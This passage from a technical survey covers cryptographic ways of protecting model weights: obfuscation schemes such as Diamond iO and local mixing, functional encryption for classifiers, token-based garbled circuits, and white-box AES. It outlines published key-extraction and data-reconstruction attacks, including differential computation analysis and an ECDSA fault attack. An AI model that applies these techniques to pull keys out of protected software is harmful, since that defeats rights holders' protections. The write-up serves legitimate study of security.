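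The new public value, 35, depends on the gate but not on the bits. If the user had added the bits instead, it would have been 12. The last wire's public value therefore depends on the whole circuit. Someone who also has the mask 10 × 35, which is 59 modulo 97, can subtract the encoding from the mask. The result is zero if the bit is 0 and nonzero if the bit is 1. The same mask does not work for a circuit that ends with a different public value.

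Diamond iO uses these encodings in three steps:

1. **Encoding the input.** The user obtains encodings of the input bits, of an FHE-encrypted copy of the hidden program, and of the FHE decryption key.
2. **Running the program.** The user carries out the FHE computation on these encodings. The user knows every bit of the FHE ciphertexts, so multiplication is possible throughout, but the ciphertexts themselves reveal nothing about the hidden program.
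3. **Decrypting the result.** FHE decryption mainly multiplies the key by the final ciphertext. The user knows the ciphertext but has the key only in encoded form, which is enough for this multiplication. The file then provides a mask that fits the correct circuit, and subtracting it reveals the output.

The first step is the main new idea. The file can't contain separate encodings for all 2^L inputs. It also can't contain encodings of both 0 and 1 for the same wire under the same secret, because their difference would reveal the secret. In the example, the first wire's encodings are 70 for 0 and 60 for 1, which differ by the secret, s = 10.

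Diamond iO gives each input its own secret. The obfuscator picks two small secret matrices for each input bit, one for 0 and one for 1, and the secret for an input is a starting secret multiplied by the matrices that match its bits. The user never sees these matrices. The file contains versions disguised in a way similar to the GGH15 multilinear map, and the user multiplies the ones that match the input. With 64 input bits, 128 disguised matrices are enough to produce encodings under 2^64 different secrets.

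The security proof for these steps covers only programs whose outputs look random. To obfuscate any other program C, the obfuscator combines each output C(x) with a hash of x, and the user later removes the hash. The proof for this part assumes an idealised hash function.

### The assumptions behind Diamond iO

The disguised matrices in the file are solutions K, with small entries, to equations of the form BK = P. Someone who has SB with small errors, for a secret S, can multiply it by K to get SP with small errors. Evasive learning with errors (evasive LWE) is the assumption that K has no other use. More exactly, if SB and SP, each with errors, look random to someone who has all the other published information, then SB with errors still looks random to someone who also has K.

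Diamond iO needs a "private-coin" version of the evasive LWE assumption, in which the process that generates the matrices and the other information keeps its random choices secret. In 2025, Hsieh, Jain and Lin, and separately Agrawal, Modi, Yadav and Yamada, found attacks on versions of private-coin evasive LWE, including a version used in the FE scheme that inspired Diamond iO. Suegami argues that designers can prevent these attacks by rounding certain values or by fixing an honestly designed pseudorandom function in advance, but blocking the known attacks doesn't show that the remaining versions of the assumption are true.

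The second new assumption, all-product LWE, is that the encodings for all 2^L inputs look random together, even though Diamond iO builds their secrets by multiplying the same few matrices. Suegami shows that ordinary LWE implies part of this. The usual proof fails for the rest because it would have to build the public matrix around one particular input, while Diamond iO uses the same matrix for every input. Whether all-product LWE follows from a better-understood assumption is an open question.

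These assumptions allow a new way of handling input bits, which Suegami and colleagues estimate in their revised paper of June 2026 to be at least 2^118 times as fast as the old one. For an obfuscated pseudorandom function, this step takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time, and FE decryption takes nearly all the rest.

That percentage also implies that even if the new step took a single operation, the whole run would take more than 10^33 operations, or over 30 million years at 10^18 operations a second. Buterin calls this kind of running time "planetary" instead of "galactic", and thinks a few more optimizations might make Diamond iO usable for some purposes.

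### Local mixing

*Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing* proposes a third approach, which repeatedly makes random changes to small parts of a program without changing what the program computes. This approach uses no lattices or elliptic curves.

For example, suppose one gate flips wire c if wire a is 1, and the next flips wire d if c is 1. Three gates can have the same effect: flip d if c is 1, flip d if a is 1, then flip c if a is 1. The obfuscator makes many such replacements, adds junk gates and moves gates past one another. The hope is that the final circuit shows no useful trace of the original.

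*Obfuscation (Part III)* (Buterin, 2026) describes a current version of the method. It first turns the program into a reversible circuit, in which no gate destroys information. An AND gate isn't reversible, because three of its four possible inputs give the same output. Reversible gates are easier to mix, since an obfuscator can replace one with an arbitrarily long sequence that has the same effect. Each ordinary gate becomes two reversible ones, so Buterin's example circuit, which adds two 2-bit numbers, grows from 8 gates to 16.

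The conversion also creates new ways to attack the program. The reversible circuit has helper wires that are supposed to start at 0, and a user could set them to 1 or run the circuit backwards. A "hardening" step is designed to prevent both. A further step restructures the circuit to make up for known weaknesses in the mixing.

Local mixing produces an ordinary circuit, so running it requires no heavy algebra at each gate. But no proof connects its security to a well-studied hard problem. Buterin compares local mixing to the design of ciphers and hash functions, which cryptographers trust because decades of attacks have failed. Local mixing has no such record, and earlier attempts to hide keys in software by similar means did badly. Its supporters hope that AI will make it possible to carry out decades' worth of attacks and repairs in a few years.

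One early implementation has failed a public test. The Obfustopia project offered $10,000 to anyone who could crack an obfuscated random program with 64 input bits, and *Breaking the $10,000 iO Bounty* is the winner's account of the attack. Later versions may be secure, but the result shows that even a large amount of mixing can leave information an attacker can use.

### An illustrative estimate

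The following calculation roughly estimates the resources needed to obfuscate two networks under standard assumptions. The first is a digit classifier with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and 10 outputs, which has 79,510 parameters. The second is a language model with a trillion parameters, producing one token.

Suppose the weights have 8 bits and the intermediate values have 16. Multiplying by a weight then takes up to 8 × 16 = 128 one-bit additions, each using about five gates, or about 640 gates per weight. At that rate, the classifier needs about 51 million gates and the language model about 6.4 × 10^14. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, but a circuit can't skip gates, so it would normally have to do the computation for every weight.

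In the first part of his series, vitalik estimates that the most rigorous obfuscation schemes have a running time of somewhat more than λ^10, which is 10^20 at λ = 100. His figure is for a whole scheme, but the estimate below makes the simplifying assumption that each gate takes 10^20 operations. For comparison, it assumes that FHE takes 10^8 operations per gate, or about 10 milliseconds on one processor core. Both rows assume a computer performing 10^18 operations a second.

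| | Digit classifier | One token from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 5.1 × 10^7 | 6.4 × 10^14 |
| FHE | 5 milliseconds | 18 hours |
| Obfuscation | 160 years | 2 billion years |

The obfuscation figures are probably too low. At λ^10 operations per gate, a pseudorandom function with a million gates would take 10^26 operations. But the estimates for Diamond iO, which is meant to be much faster than the standard schemes, imply more than 10^33. The FHE figures may be too high, since practical systems process many numbers at once instead of going gate by gate.

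Sora and Enrico cite a benchmark of the encodings used in Diamond iO that helps explain the gap. A tree of 1,023 gates on encoded bits took 9.4 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds per gate, which is similar to the assumed speed of FHE. But Diamond iO runs FHE on top of these encodings, so each gate of the original program becomes an entire FHE calculation. If that calculation takes 10^8 steps at 9 milliseconds each, a single gate of the original program takes about ten days. The actual time is longer still, because deeper calculations accumulate larger errors and need larger matrices.

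### Obfuscating only the last step

It may be unnecessary to obfuscate every gate in the network. Garg and colleagues' 2013 method obfuscates only the small program that checks the FHE computation and decrypts the answer. The total computation is then the FHE evaluation of the network plus one run of the small program, whose size need not depend on the number of weights. If that program had a million gates, running it would take about three years at λ^10 operations per gate.

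The small program has to read a record of every gate, so its input grows with the network. Sora and Enrico propose replacing this record with a SNARK, a short proof that someone has carried out a long computation correctly. But lattice-based SNARKs take more than 10 kilobytes, so the obfuscated program would need over 80,000 input bits. The Diamond iO prototype supported only a few input bits in mid-2025.

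Short proofs (SNARKs) also weaken the security argument. Convincing SNARK proofs of false statements exist, although nobody can find one efficiently. The 2013 argument swaps two versions of the small program, and these would differ on inputs that contain such a proof, so indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) would no longer guarantee that the swap is hidden. The argument would need a stronger notion, such as differing-inputs obfuscation.

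If designers could solve these problems, the file could be reasonably small, though the program would still be slow. The owner could encrypt the weights with an ordinary cipher, which adds almost nothing to their length, and include the cipher's key in FHE-encrypted form. The user would then recover the weights under FHE without seeing them. The 2013 method needs two encrypted copies, so a trillion 8-bit weights would take up about 2 TB, plus the obfuscated program. If the function determines the weights, no method could make the file much smaller than the compressed weights, because the file has to contain the same information.

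File size and running time can also trade off. Carmer and colleagues obfuscated an 8-bit pseudorandom function in two ways. One produced a 121 GB file that took 5 minutes to run, and the other a 13 GB file that took 29 minutes.

### Could obfuscation become practical?

Optimists point to other kinds of cryptography that were once far too slow to use. vitalik compares obfuscation today to SNARKs in 2010, and hopes researchers will remove one bottleneck after another until a program takes a day to run on a powerful graphics processor. Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, thought practical use was probably a very long way off, but drew a similar comparison with FHE.

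In February 2026, Intel demonstrated Heracles, an FHE chip it had developed over five years. According to Bits Bytes and Bricks' *Heracles and the FHE Hardware Race* (2026), it performs seven basic FHE operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a high-end server processor. If special hardware sped up obfuscation 5,547-fold, the estimate for the digit classifier would fall from 160 years to 11 days. One token from the language model would still take about 370,000 years.

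Reaching vitalik's goal would therefore require much better algorithms. A processor that performs 10^15 operations a second completes about 9 × 10^19 in a day, which isn't enough to obfuscate even one gate at λ^10 operations per gate. A day per run might be acceptable for a program that counts the votes in an election or releases a key once. But a language model needs a separate run for each token, so a 500-token answer would take more than 16 months.

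The largest efficiency gains so far have come from giving up well-tested assumptions. Diamond iO relies on a family of assumptions that attackers have already partly disproved, and local mixing has no hardness proof at all. The Diamond iO team's plans for faster code use Ring-LWE, a structured form of LWE whose security is now in doubt because of Anthropic's quantum algorithm. SNARKs and FHE also needed new assumptions, but obfuscation would be riskier for a network's owner because nobody can recall the file if an attack appears later.

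## Can functional encryption protect a classifier instead?

Functional encryption (FE) is a step towards indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), but simple versions of it can already run small classifiers in seconds. These versions hide the input but not the classifier. The known ways of hiding both require someone with a secret key to take part in every query.

### Three roles

An authority creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data, and keeps a master secret key. It uses the master key to derive a separate key for each function f it approves. An evaluator who holds the key for f and an encryption of x learns f(x) and nothing more about x.

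*Illuminating the Dark or how to recover what should not be seen* (Carpov, Fontaine and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug company that wants to run a neural network on patients' records. The company shows its network to a health authority, which would reject a network that simply copied its input to its output. If the authority approves the network, it issues a key, and patients send their encrypted records directly to the company. Patients have to trust the authority not to approve harmful functions or collude with the company.

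Under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the company would get only an encrypted result, so someone else would have to decrypt it for every patient. That person would also need a way to check that the ciphertext contained f(x) and not, say, x itself. With FE, the authority is needed only once per study. In *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption*, Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues (2019) point out that FE would suit a spam filter, which has to sort encrypted mail while the recipient is offline.

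### A linear classifier on encrypted data

Abdalla, Bourse and colleagues show in *Simple Functional Encryption Schemes for Inner Products* how to reveal a weighted sum of encrypted numbers. Suppose a classifier gives a patient the score 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ and reports a high risk if the score is at least 5. The example below uses the powers of 2 modulo 23, so exponents are taken modulo 11.

1. Setup. The authority picks a secret number for each feature, here 3, 5 and 2, and publishes 2^3, 2^5 and 2^2, which are 8, 9 and 4.
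2. Encryption. A patient with features (1, 2, 1) picks a random r = 2. The ciphertext consists of 2^r = 4 and the three values 8^r × 2^1, 9^r × 2^2 and 4^r × 2^1, which are 13, 2 and 9.
3. Key. The authority combines its secret numbers using the classifier's weights. This gives 2 × 3 + 1 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 17, or 6 modulo 11. The company receives the number 6 along with the weights.
4. Decryption. The company raises the three values to the weights and multiplies them, which gives 13^2 × 2^1 × 9^3 = 3. It then divides by 4^6 = 2 and gets 13, which is 2^7. The score is 7.

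The division removes the random part of the ciphertext and leaves 2 raised to the score. The company finds the score by trying possible exponents, which is also feasible in a large group if scores stay small. A version based on learning with errors (LWE) avoids this search.

Security depends on the Decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption. Suppose an attacker with the company's key wants to know whether a ciphertext contains (1, 2, 1) or (2, 0, 1), which both score 7. Abdalla and colleagues show that the attacker can't distinguish either ciphertext from an encryption of a random point on the line through the two inputs. Every point on that line scores 7, so the key doesn't help. Their proof requires the attacker to choose the two inputs before seeing the public key. Agrawal, Libert and Stehlé removed this restriction in *Fully Secure Functional Encryption for Inner Products, from Standard Assumptions*.

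Any such scheme fails if a company holds too many keys. With keys for three independent lists of weights, the company gets three equations in x₁, x₂ and x₃ and can solve them for the patient's data.

### Adding a squaring layer

Quadratic schemes can also multiply pairs of encrypted numbers, which is enough for a network whose hidden neurons square their inputs. For example, a neuron that computes (2x₁ + x₂)² outputs 4x₁² + 4x₁x₂ + x₂², a sum of products of two inputs.

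Ryffel and colleagues do this with a bilinear map, which multiplies two numbers hidden in exponents. To encrypt a pair of values x and y, the data owner forms the lists (x, γs) and (y, −t), where s and t belong to the master key and γ is random. A random matrix scrambles the first list and a matching matrix scrambles the second, so that the matrices cancel when the evaluator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds the results. This gives xy − γst. With x = 1, y = 2, s = 3, t = 5 and γ = 2, it is 2 − 30 = −28. The function key contains st = 15 in an exponent and the ciphertext contains γ in an exponent, so the evaluator can add back γst = 30 and recover the product, 2.

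A general quadratic function of a 784-pixel image has more than 600,000 coefficients per class. Ryffel and colleagues reduce the work by first combining the pixels into 40 weighted sums, which anyone can do on the ciphertexts. The evaluator then squares these sums and combines the squares into class scores, using only 80 bilinear-map operations.

*Reading in the Dark* (Dufour-Sans, Gay and Pointcheval, 2018) classified 97.54% of handwritten digits correctly with an earlier version. Ryffel and colleagues used images of digits in two printed fonts and reached over 97.7% by adding unencrypted layers after the squaring layer. On an ordinary processor, encrypting an image took 12.1 seconds and evaluating it took 2.97 seconds. Each function key is one group element plus the function's coefficients. At 4 bits per coefficient, the whole encrypted part of a network with ten outputs takes about 16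 KB.

Their security proof uses an idealised model of bilinear groups. Gay's *A New Paradigm for Public-Key Functional Encryption for Degree-2 Polynomials* gives a quadratic scheme proven secure under standard assumptions.

Practical schemes still support only polynomials of degree two or less. *SoK* (2025), a survey of privacy technologies for AI, calls for a wider range of functions. Much recent work instead lets several parties contribute encrypted inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning from Partial Decryption Verifiable Threshold Multi-Client Functional Encryption* (2025) applies this to federated learning, in which participants train a shared model without pooling their data. *A New Construction Method for More Efficient Quadratic One-Time Noisy Multi-Client...* (Zalonis, Scheu-Hachtel and Armknecht, 2026) makes quadratic schemes of this kind more efficient. FHE may offer a route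 to more general functions. In May 2026, PSE announced a series of articles on FHE decryption keys that work for only one circuit.

### What the hidden layer reveals

FE evaluation ends with decryption, so the output of one encrypted layer can't be the input to another. The evaluator therefore sees the squaring layer's numerical output, even if the application needs only a label.

Ryffel and colleagues tested what those numbers reveal by training a second network to identify the font from the ten outputs of a classifier meant to recognise only the digit. The second network was right 93.5% of the time, and 96.9% when all the images showed the same digit, compared with 50% for guessing.

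Carpov and colleagues went further and tried to reconstruct the images. Given only the predicted digit, their attacking network produced the average image of that digit. Given ten outputs from the encrypted layer, it reproduced recognisable features of the writer's handwriting. They also tested a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. With six to ten outputs, an attacker could infer a person's sex with high confidence. These attacks use only values that the evaluator is supposed to receive, so they don't break the encryption.

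The simplest defence is to reveal fewer outputs. When Ryffel and colleagues cut the number of outputs from ten to four, the attacker's accuracy at identifying fonts fell to 76.4%. With three outputs, the classifier still recognised 97.1% of digits, about two percentage points below its best. In the experiments of Carpov and colleagues, a single output leaked hardly more than the label did, but the classifier's accuracy was only a little over 70%.

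Ryffel and colleagues also trained the classifier against a simulated attacker, rewarding it for recognising digits and penalising it whenever the attacker identified the font. Ten other types of attacking model then identified the font only 52.5% to 58.9% of the time. This training protects only the feature the designer thought of. Carpov and colleagues argue that their reconstruction attack would still work, and Ryffel and colleagues acknowledge that protecting every other feature is an open problem.

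Another defence adds noise to the result. *Differentially Private Functional Encryption* (Zalonis, Armknecht and Scheu-Hachtel, 2024) builds the noise into FE, and *Enhancing Noisy Functional Encryption for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Scheu-Hachtel and Zalonis, 2025) extends this to more flexible groups of data owners. Noise suits statistics about many people better than a classification of one person, because the classification has to depend on that person's data.

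The most thorough defence keeps the hidden layers encrypted. In *Fully Encrypted Machine Learning Protocol using Functional Encryption* (Hong, Kim and colleagues), the key for each hidden layer produces a fresh encryption of that layer's output, which the next key can process. The encryption step must be linear so that combining it with a quadratic layer still gives a quadratic function. The evaluator sees only the final class scores, but the time needed rises from seconds to hours, even for tiny networks.

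| | Ryffel and colleagues | Hong and colleagues, flower data | Hong and colleagues, breast cancer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input values | 784 | 4 | 9 |
| Squaring neurons in the hidden layer | 40 | 4 | 4 |
| Creating keys | 94 milliseconds | 1.05 hours | 3.61 hours |
| Encrypting one input | 12.1 seconds | 0.93 seconds | 1.13 seconds |
| Evaluating one input | 2.97 seconds | 1.11 hours | 3.32 hours |

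The key distributor in this protocol also has to make separate keys for each client.

### Hiding the classifier too

In all these experiments, the evaluator knows the classifier. The key for the three-feature example includes the weights 2, 1 and 3, because decryption uses them as exponents. A developer who gave customers such a key would reveal the model to them. Ryffel and colleagues leave the problem of hiding the function to future work.

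A public-key scheme that did hide f would be an obfuscator. A customer could encrypt any input, apply the function key and get the answer, so the two keys together would form a program that anyone could run but not read. This would not protect a linear classifier. If the classifier had three weights, a customer could recover them by encrypting (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and applying the function key to each.

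Function-hiding FE is therefore available only in the secret-key setting, where encryption also requires a secret key (Alborch Escobar, 2024). By definition, an attacker who sees only keys and ciphertexts can't tell which of two collections of functions and inputs they came from, provided that corresponding functions give the same results on corresponding inputs.

For weighted sums, the owner can multiply the list of weights by a secret matrix and each input by the matrix's inverse, then put both results in the exponents of group elements that have a bilinear map. The matrices cancel when the evaluator uses the map to combine them. But queries still reveal a linear classifier's weights, and 784 well-chosen queries are enough if its inputs are 784-pixel images.

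### Garbled circuits and tokens

For general circuits, the oldest way to hide both the program and its input is a garbled circuit, introduced by Andrew Yao in the 1980s. The owner gives every wire two random labels, one for 0 and one for 1. Each gate becomes a table of four encrypted rows, each containing an output label that only the matching pair of input labels can decrypt. Someone with one label for each input wire can decrypt one row per gate until they reach the result, without learning which bits the intermediate labels represent.

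This is safe for only one input. A second input would give the user both labels for some wires, which would let them decrypt more rows and expose the gates, so the owner would have to send a new garbled circuit for every query. If each row takes 16 bytes, the digit classifier with 51 million gates from the earlier estimate would need about 3.3 GB per image.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues made garbled circuits reusable in *Reusable Garbled Circuits and Succinct Functional Encryption* (2013), using an FE scheme for one function key:

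1. The owner encrypts the model C with an ordinary cipher under a secret key k, which gives a ciphertext E.
2. The owner issues an FE key for the function that takes k and x, uses k to decrypt E, and runs the resulting model on x. The recipient can see E but not C.
3. For each query, the owner encrypts the pair (k, x) under the FE scheme and sends the result, called a token.
4. The recipient applies the FE key to the token and gets C(x).

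The FE scheme inside this construction uses FHE. The token contains an FHE encryption of k and x, together with a small single-use garbled circuit that performs FHE decryption. The recipient runs the model under FHE and gets an encrypted answer. Another form of encryption then releases only the garbled circuit's labels that match this ciphertext, so the recipient can decrypt the answer and nothing else. Security follows from LWE. The token's size depends on the input length and circuit depth, but not on the number of gates.

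Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues call this arrangement token-based obfuscation. The recipient holds the whole scrambled model but learns only the answers for which the owner has issued tokens. The impossibility theorem for virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation doesn't apply, because the attack in its proof relies on running the program on new inputs without the owner's help.

Carpov and colleagues described general FE as mostly theoretical in 2020. The token scheme also needs a separate FE ciphertext for every bit of output. A digit label takes four bits, but each word or word fragment from a language model takes about 17. The model runs once for each word or fragment, so a long answer could require hundreds of exchanges with the owner. A circuit that generated the whole answer at once would avoid this, but it would be far deeper.

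### How close is this to giving a model away?

Token-based obfuscation moves most of the computation to the recipient, but the owner still decides who can use the model and how often. The owner can therefore limit extraction and distillation more easily than with an ordinary obfuscated file. In the basic scheme the owner sees every input, although the two parties could use further cryptography to create tokens without revealing the inputs to the owner.

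For the recipient, this is closer to using a hosted model than to owning a copy. The file is useless offline, and it stops working if the owner goes out of business. Issuing tokens in advance doesn't help much, because the owner would have to know the inputs, and if they did, they could send the answers instead.

The owner can't avoid this by publishing one encryption of k and letting recipients encrypt their own x. An FE scheme that combined the two would let anyone run the model on any input, so it would again be an obfuscator, with the same drawbacks. A secure chip holding k could issue tokens in the owner's place, but the weights would then be only as safe as the chip.

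At present, a developer who can afford to run a server has little reason to use tokens, because an ordinary server also keeps the weights secret and answers far faster. If FE for large circuits became efficient enough, tokens would make sense for a developer who could stay online but couldn't afford to run the model for everyone.

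## What happened when secret keys were hidden in software?

Companies needed to protect secrets in programs that run on their customers' machines long before anyone had a plausible general obfuscator. Since 2002, many have used white-box cryptography, which hides a cipher's key inside code that an attacker can read, run and change. The cipher is usually AES, a worldwide standard that encrypts 16 bytes at a time, often with a 128-bit key.

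One major use of hidden keys is digital rights management. A film service sends customers encrypted films and a player that decrypts them. The player hides the key even from customers who are allowed to watch the films. Chow, Eisen and colleagues (2002) explain in *White-Box Cryptography and an AES Implementation* that the danger is someone extracting the key and publishing it. The key is only 16 bytes long, and once it is public, other people can use it to get round the protection on their own machines. An attacker who can misuse only one copy of the player does much less damage.

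### Turning a cipher into tables

AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. In each round, the cipher adds key material to every byte, replaces the result using a public table called the S-box, and rearranges the bytes. Every round except the last also mixes the bytes in groups of four. A single table of all the cipher's outputs would take up 5.4 × 10^39 bytes, so Chow and colleagues use about 3,000 small tables instead.

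A toy cipher on the digits 0 to 4 shows how they hide the key. It has two rounds. Each round adds a secret digit modulo 5 and looks up the result in a public table S, which turns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 0, 4, 1 and 2. The secret digits are 2 and 4. The developer merges each round's addition and lookup into a single table:

| Input to the table | Round 1, plain | Round 1, encoded | Round 2, plain | Round 2, encoded |
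|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Anyone who can read the plain tables can work out the key. Round 1 turns 0 into 4, and S produces 4 only from 2, so the first secret digit is 2.

The encoded tables use a random renaming, which here turns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 1, 4, 0, 2 and 3. The first table applies the renaming to its outputs and the second undoes it on its inputs, much as Kilian's random matrices cancel between steps. The first table now turns an input of 0 into 3 instead of 4, and the second still turns the result into 1. On its own, the first encoded table reveals nothing about the secret digit, because every possible digit would produce the same table under some renaming.

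In AES, a table for mixing four bytes at once would take 17 GB, so Chow and colleagues split this step into smaller tables that limit each renaming to 4 bits. There are about 2 × 10^13 such renamings, but none of them changes how often a value occurs. In a 16 × 16 grid of the S-box, the first halves of the bytes in one column include six values twice and four values once, a pattern no other column has. An attacker could use such patterns to match encoded tables to the S-box, so the design adds random linear maps that spread each bit across a byte or a group of four bytes.

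The program also takes encoded input and returns encoded output, and other parts of the application add and remove these external encodings. Someone who copies only the tables gets a program that doesn't compute ordinary AES under any key. The tables take up 770,048 bytes and need 3,104 lookups per block, compared with 4,352 bytes and about 300 operations for a fast unprotected version.

Saxena and Wyseur point out that the design came with no definition of obfuscation and no security proof. Chow and colleagues instead counted how many combinations of hidden parts could produce the same table. The weakest tables had about 2^48 combinations, which would take three days to search at a billion steps a second. Chow and colleagues left attacks on several tables at once for others to study.

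### Stripping the encodings

A companion paper, *A White-Box DES Implementation for DRM Applications*, presented a design for the older cipher DES. Jacob, Boneh and Felten soon broke that design by attacking its outer rounds. The external encodings protected the AES version from their attack, but a different attack broke it in 2004. In *Cryptanalysis of a White Box AES Implementation*, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi (2005) recover the key by studying the tables of a whole round together.

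The attacker varies one input byte and holds three others fixed. An output byte then equals Q(t + β), where t depends on the varied byte, β depends on the fixed bytes, and Q is the unknown output encoding. (The plus sign means bitwise addition without carrying.) Changing one of the fixed bytes changes only β, so comparing the outputs before and after shows the attacker how adding a constant to a value changes its encoding. The key, the S-box and the input encoding cancel out in this comparison.

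Suppose the same comparison on the toy cipher shows that adding some constant turns 1 into 4, 4 into 0, 0 into 2, 2 into 3, and 3 into 1. Following the chain gives 1, 4, 0, 2, 3, which is the secret renaming in order. The attacker doesn't know which digit comes first or how large the constant is, so 20 of the 120 possible renamings remain.

When the values are bytes, the attacker collects the encoded form of all 256 constants. These determine Q except for an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant. The next round's input encoding undoes Q, so the attacker also knows that encoding except for an affine map.

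The attacker can work out the rest from the public parts of AES. The mixing step multiplies bytes only by 1, 2 or 3, which nearly determines the linear maps. The attacker then tries 65,536 combinations of the last unknowns and checks whether undoing the S-box leaves an affine map. Only the correct combination does, and it exposes the key material. AES derives each round key from the one before, so recovering two consecutive round keys is enough to put the bytes in order and calculate the original key.

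The attack takes fewer than 2^30 steps, about a billion, and almost no memory. *Revisiting the BGE Attack on a White-Box AES Implementation* (De Mulder, Roelse and Preneel, 2013) reduced this to 2^22 steps, about four million. It also showed that a 2010 design meant to resist the attack was the same as the 2002 design, and equally vulnerable. Billet and colleagues did not conclude that white-box ciphers are impossible, partly because their attack exploits details of AES.

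### Attacks that don't require understanding the code

The 2004 attack works only if the attacker knows what each table does, and a company can make that hard to find out. Differential computation analysis (DCA), which Bos, Hubain, Michiels and Teuwen introduced in 2016, removes this obstacle. Alpirez Bock, Brzuska and colleagues (2018) call it the first automated attack on white-box cryptography. It adapts power analysis, which recovers a smartcard's key from small changes in the card's electricity use:

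1. Run the program on many random inputs and record a trace of each run, such as the memory addresses and values the program uses.
2. Guess one byte of the key. For each input, calculate one bit that the S-box would output if the guess were right.
3. Sort the traces into two groups by that bit, and compare the groups' averages at every point in the run.
4. Repeat this for all 256 possible values of the byte. A wrong guess sorts the traces almost at random, while the right one usually produces a clear difference wherever the program handles a value related to the bit.

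Guessing a 16-byte key one byte at a time takes only 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses. Bos, Hubain and colleagues (2017), in *White-Box Cryptography*, stress that the attacker needs no knowledge of the tables or laborious reverse engineering. The basic attack needs ordinary inputs or outputs, so unknown external encodings can prevent it.

Renaming values often fails to hide the relationship that DCA detects. When the sixteen 4-bit values are renamed at random, a given bit of the original value is completely unrelated to a given bit of the renamed value in only 38% of renamings. In the other 62%, the two bits agree or disagree more often than chance, which shows up in the averages.

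Designers responded with masking, which splits each value into several random pieces. A smartcard can generate the randomness in hardware, but Bos and Michiels point out that an attacker who controls the computer can switch off its random number generator. The program therefore has to derive its randomness from the input, using code the attacker can examine.

Charlès and Udovenko (2025) report in *S5* that a 2024 attack broke the last masking scheme that had resisted the main automated attacks. They propose hiding the real calculation among dummy ones and then masking the result, and prove that this resists three known types of attack. Applying the two defences in the opposite order leaves a weakness. In *Haystack ciphers* (2025), they define a minimum standard for such defences. They conclude that no design clearly meets this standard yet, but they think existing tools could make one possible.

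### The WhibOx contests

Many companies rely on their own secret designs, which outsiders can't easily evaluate. WhibOx's *CHES 2017 Capture the Flag Challenge* (2017) was the first of four public contests meant to test such designs. Designers submitted source code containing a key, without having to explain how the code worked, and anyone could download it and try to extract the key.

| Edition | Algorithm | Entries | Broken during the contest | Longest survival |
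|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES | 94, one invalid | All valid entries | 28 days |
| 2019 | AES | 27 | 24 | 51 days |
| 2021 | ECDSA signatures | 97 | All | 35 hours |
| 2024 | ECDSA signatures | 47 | All | Almost 5 days |

Attackers broke most entries in the 2017 WhibOx contest within a day. Treff (2019), in *Security assessment of WhibOx 2017 candidates*, counts only 13 that earned any points, which required surviving at least one day. Carmer, Malozemoff and Raykova, who also built obfuscators from multilinear maps, were on a team whose score corresponds to surviving eight days. The WhibOx (2019) results list three entries as unbroken when the contest closed, but attackers later broke those too.

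The third edition switched to ECDSA, a method for signing messages, and Barbu, Beullens and colleagues (2022), in *ECDSA White-Box Implementations*, report that 37 teams took part in the attacks. ECDSA is especially vulnerable to someone who can interfere with the program. A signature contains two numbers, r and s, where

s = (h + r × d) / n.

Here h is a hash of the message, d is the secret key, and n is a secret number for that signature. An attacker can rerun the program with the same n but corrupt r partway through. The two signatures then give two equations that the attacker can solve for the two unknowns, n and d. In *Attacks against Whitebox ECDSA and Countermeasures*, Bauer (2022) lists such faults among the automated attacks that broke every entry and considers them difficult to prevent by obfuscation.

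In 2024, the leading team of attackers, mostly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, broke 46 of the 47 entries. This team and one from the security company IDEMIA took the top two places as designers, and the scores in WhibOx (2024) imply that they broke each other's best entry. The WhibOx site lists no later edition.

These results are strong evidence against relying on a fixed key in a standalone program. They are weaker evidence against relying on a complete commercial product, because contestants had to implement the ordinary algorithm and couldn't use external encodings, special hardware or updates. But the 2024 prizes totaled only $2,000, and a pirate may have much more to gain.

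### The case for imperfect protection

Chow and colleagues did not promise permanent security. They compare their method to smartcards, which companies use widely even though attackers sometimes break them. If a video service changes its keys often, each key only has to stay hidden briefly, and a successful attack might expose only part of a film. The service can also give each customer different tables and tie the software to one device.

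Changing the keys helps less once an attack is automated, because the attacker can run the same tools on each update, so the defender has to change the design as well. Alpirez Bock and colleagues wrote in 2018 that every public white-box implementation had proved vulnerable to key extraction, while companies continued to deploy the technique widely. Wide deployment doesn't show that the commercial designs are secure, since companies may consider limited protection worth paying for.

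Another approach makes the program hard to copy instead of hiding the key completely. An attacker can't shrink an incompressible program much without losing its function. Cryptographers have designed ciphers that use a very large table, generated from a short master key that the program itself doesn't contain. If each encryption looks up 100 random entries, someone who copies 90% of the table can complete only about 0.003% of encryptions. Many of these ciphers remain unbroken, but anyone who can copy the full table can use it in place of the key.

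This helps against malware that has to send a stolen program over a slow or monitored connection. A large model has some of the same protection, since a trillion 8-bit weights take up 1 TB. But size does not protect against a customer who legitimately received the whole file. Models are also easier to shrink than these tables, because they usually still work with rounded weights.

### Hiding only the constants

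Hiding a key in a known cipher is a special case of hiding the constants in a program whose structure is public. In *OBSCURE*, Mercadier, Nguyen and colleagues give pre-trained neural networks as another case, and demonstrate their system on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They consider obfuscation in software alone either insecure or infeasible, so they rely on a small tamper-resistant chip.

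The user's computer stores the constants and all intermediate values in encrypted form. For each short group of instructions, it sends the relevant values to the chip, which decrypts them, does the calculation and returns an encrypted result. The encryption ties every value to its place in the program and to one run. This stops users from combining values from different inputs, which the first general obfuscators also had to prevent.

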